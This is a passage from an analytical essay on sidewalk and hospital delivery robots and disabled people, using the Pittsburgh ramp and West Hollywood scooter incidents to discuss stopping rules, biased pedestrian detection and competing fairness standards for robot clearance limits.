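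Bennett and colleagues, who include Ackerman, say the robots were back after four days. CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus* reports that Starship had changed its maps to leave extra room at crossings and that the university promised human supervision during the new tests. The pilot ended when the pandemic began. In October 2020, Pennsylvania passed a law that classes delivery robots as pedestrians and allows them to weigh up to 550 pounds (about 250 kg). A legislator had raised Ackerman's experience at a hearing and was told that the state hoped towns would ask companies for adequate plans, though towns had no power to override the state law.

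Starship's second statement led many commenters to abuse Ackerman. They accused her of whining and told her to come back when she was in hospital. She began to doubt herself and felt unsafe on her own campus. In *Ableist memes aren't funny*, Soloff describes mocking memes on the university's Reddit page and a user who claimed to be exposing a hoax. Soloff thought that Ackerman's first account was not completely accurate, but that the access problem she raised was real.

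### A collision in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter home in West Hollywood when he met a Serve Robotics robot. His video shows it swerving in front of him. He told the video agency Storyful that it kept blocking him, then cut him off and stopped, so his scooter ran into the back of it, according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. He also said it backed into him. He told the Los Angeles Times that his scooter had been malfunctioning since the collision, in an article that Disability Scoop republished as *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*.

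According to Suggest, Serve denied that the robot had reversed and said it had stopped abruptly as a safety feature. But the company accepted much of the rest, admitting to the Los Angeles Times that its system for predicting where pedestrians were going and giving way to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state, as Chaney was accelerating to get around it.

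The video had more than 26 million views within two weeks. Some viewers accused Chaney of staging the crash to sue the company, others mocked his disability, and he received death threats. Comments on his own TikTok account were mostly more sympathetic. He said he did not want to sue and asked Serve to set up an accessibility council.

Serve promised technical improvements. By summer 2026 it had an accessibility manager, Michele Lee, who uses a wheelchair. In *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone*, Lee describes testing additional sounds and lights on the robots. These may help people notice a robot, but Chaney had seen this one and needed it to move.

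West Hollywood already had a group of disabled residents to consult, its Disabilities Advisory Board. Earlier in 2025, city staff had shown the board their recommendations for a permanent robot programme, and four members of the public had expressed strong concerns. Twelve days after the collision, two board members raised it at a meeting. Staff encouraged the board to take its concerns about expanding the programme to the public comment periods of other city bodies (City of West Hollywood, *Disabilities Advisory Board Minutes*, 2025). In December the council considered an ordinance on delivery robots and agreements with their operators (City of West Hollywood, 2025).

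An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) praises a programme that began on 1 January 2026, because companies pay a daily fee for each robot, which helps fund sidewalk repairs, and the robots report obstacles to an app for blind people. These measures benefit disabled pedestrians, but a smoother pavement doesn't stop a robot from cutting in front of someone on a mobility scooter. Later minutes of a City of West Hollywood board record a resident still asking for action on robots and scooters that obstruct the sidewalks.

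Ackerman and Chaney both had evidence, an audience and some skill at making a case, yet both suffered badly for speaking up. Other people will have seen what happened to them, so an audit should let people report problems privately. A company that disputes a complaint should avoid publishing a statement that turns strangers against the person who made it.

### When stopping blocks the way

A wider comfort limit would not have helped Ackerman. The robot was standing still on the ramp, so it was not approaching anyone. A controller with a 1.2 m limit might have backed away from her, but if people were standing behind it, it would have stayed on the ramp and still satisfied the rule against moving closer.

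She needed a rule about a place instead of a rule about a person. The barrier function from the start can express it:

h(x) = dist(robot, ramp) − r

The robot keeps h at zero or more while it waits, so it never waits within distance r of a ramp. It may still cross the ramp when the way ahead is clear. Starship's new maps had a similar effect. Ackerman doubted that every corner had a suitable place for a robot to wait. Where there is none, the robot should use another crossing.

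Width matters away from the ramps too. On a pavement 1.8 m wide, a robot 0.6 m wide that stops in the middle leaves 0.6 m on each side, which is too narrow for a wheelchair 0.7 m wide. If the robot pulls over to the edge before it stops, it leaves 1.2 m. A person on foot can get past in both cases, so a test with able-bodied staff might not show the problem.

In West Hollywood, a distance rule might have helped at one moment and done harm at the next. Streeter (2026), in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, says that Serve's robots brake at about half the acceleration of gravity, much as pedestrians and cyclists do, and that people take up to a second to react when they are paying attention and up to two when distracted. Suppose a robot and a scooter are both travelling at 1.5 m/s, one behind the other, and can brake equally hard. If the robot stops without warning, the scooter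 rider needs a gap of at least

1.5 m/s × 1 s = 1.5 m

to avoid hitting it, or 3 m if distracted. A rule against cutting in less than 3 m ahead of a moving person would probably have prevented the collision. A simpler rule, to stop when anyone comes close, is more or less what the robot followed when Chaney hit it.

Girma encountered the same behaviour at a lower speed. She turned round on a pavement in Mountain View, and a Starship robot stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose. She waited for it to back up, but it stayed there until she walked around it. The robot avoided a collision, but Girma, who could neither see nor hear it, had to do all the work of getting past.

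Designers should therefore treat stopping as one option among several, and often a poor one. A robot in someone's way should first move aside, slowly and in a predictable direction, and stop only if moving would be riskier. If it can't move, it needs help. Streeter says Serve's robots flag such situations to a remote supervisor, but he doesn't say how quickly the supervisor must respond, and ten seconds may be too long for someone waiting in the road.

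### People the robot fails to detect

All these rules depend on the robot detecting the person. Suppose it misses a share u of a group, and that everyone it misses is uncomfortable because it drives as if they weren't there. If r is the discomfort rate among people it does detect, the rate for the whole group is

(1 − u) × r + u

With the 1.69 m default, r is 5% for group B. If the robot fails to detect one in 20 people in that group, r rises to almost 10%. Widening the limit to 3 m would still leave 5% uncomfortable, because a wider limit doesn't help people the robot hasn't detected.

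Researchers have mostly tested this on images taken from cars. In the earlier results that Khoshkdahan and colleagues summarize, detection software missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Its miss rate was 1.19% higher for women than for men, and its precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in poor light. One of the studies they cite found stronger biases at night. A newer review of face detection research, in *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), found that darker-skinned people were at a disadvantage in every study it covered. But women were easier to detect than men in one study and harder in another.

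Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and compared the results by posture. They did not test age, sex or skin colour themselves. The detectors did worse with people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight or who were side-on to the camera. A person waiting by a corridor wall with arms down would fit all three descriptions as a robot approached along the corridor. Someone reading a phone has bent elbows and may be easier to detect.

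Hiding people's legs reduced detection more than hiding their head or upper body. Even the best detector's miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher when the right knee was out of sight. A walking frame, blanket or bedside table could hide a patient's legs, though the study didn't test hospital equipment.

The choice of detector mattered more than any difference between age groups, sexes or skin colours in the earlier studies. At the same confidence setting, the best detector missed 5.6% of pedestrians and another missed 41.9%. The best detector also had the smallest differences between postures, so a buyer would not have had to trade accuracy for fairness here.

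These figures may be too pessimistic for a hospital robot, which detects people at closer range and often has lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and doesn't depend on skin colour. But extra sensors also miss some things. In March 2026, a Serve robot hit a glass bus shelter in Chicago after failing to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database.

A hospital can't measure such differences by watching its corridor. If a detector misses 10% of adults and 13.5% of children, it takes about 1,300 images of each group to show the difference. Even the *WIDER-FAIR* collection has only 609 images in the smallest of its eight combinations of ethnicity and sex. The manufacturer is much better placed to run this test, so the hospital should ask for miss rates by group before it buys. It should then check a few dozen difficult cases itself, such as a child behind a trolley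 or a dark-skinned patient in a dim corridor.

### Three standards of fairness

Once the audit is complete, someone has to decide which differences are unfair. At least three standards are reasonable, and they lead to different limits in the invented corridor.

One standard is that discomfort rates should be equal across groups. At a rate of 5%, group A gets a limit of 1.21 m and group B gets 1.69 m. This standard is easy to check, but it is also satisfied by limits of 0.80 m for A and 1.20 m for B, which make half of each group uncomfortable. It therefore needs a ceiling on the rate, or an owner could meet it by treating everyone badly. It also counts uncomfortable people without measuring how bad the experience is for each of them.

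Giving priority to the worst off addresses the second weakness. A wheelchair user who can't step aside probably suffers more from a close pass than a person on foot does, so 5% in each group would not be good enough. Reducing B's rate to 1% requires a limit of 1.90 m, while A's can stay at 1.21 m. Deciding who is worst off is difficult. If the robot is carrying laundry, the person in the wheelchair is worst off. If it is bringing a meal to a patient who can't get out of bed, the patient may be worst off, and then the robot should pass at whatever gap the corridor allows. Everyone else can also have to give up a great deal for a very small improvement for the worst off.

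A third standard is equal access, meaning that everyone can use the space with about the same ease. Suppose a person in a wheelchair 0.7 m wide is coming along the corridor. With the robot against one wall and the wheelchair against the other, the gap is

2.4 − 0.6 − 0.7 = 1.1 m

Under this standard, the robot should pull over to the wall and let the person pass at 1.1 m, although 63% of group B would like more room. If the robot required 1.69 m, it and the person could end up facing each other until one backed out.

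| Standard | Limit for A | Limit for B | When the robot meets a wheelchair user in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal discomfort rates, at 5% | 1.21 m | 1.69 m | it stays out until the person has gone |
| Priority to the worst off | 1.21 m | 1.90 m, or less if a patient's need is greater | it stays out, unless the errand is urgent |
| Equal access | what the space allows | 1.1 m | it pulls over and lets the person pass |

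Equal access fits the Pittsburgh case best. Even if the robot had made people on foot and people in wheelchairs uncomfortable at the same rate, it would still have blocked the ramp only for the people who needed it. But equal access is too weak a standard by itself, because a corridor can be formally open to a patient who avoids it out of fear.

A hospital can combine these standards. It would be reasonable to require equal access first, since a person who can't get off the road or out of a ward has a more serious complaint than one who would like another 50 cm of space. Where the robot can keep the way clear at several distances, priority to the worst off is the better guide, because it takes account of how much a close pass hurts. Equal discomfort rates are most useful as a warning sign. A large difference between groups doesn't prove that the rule is unfair, but the hospital should have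 to explain it to the group with the higher rate.
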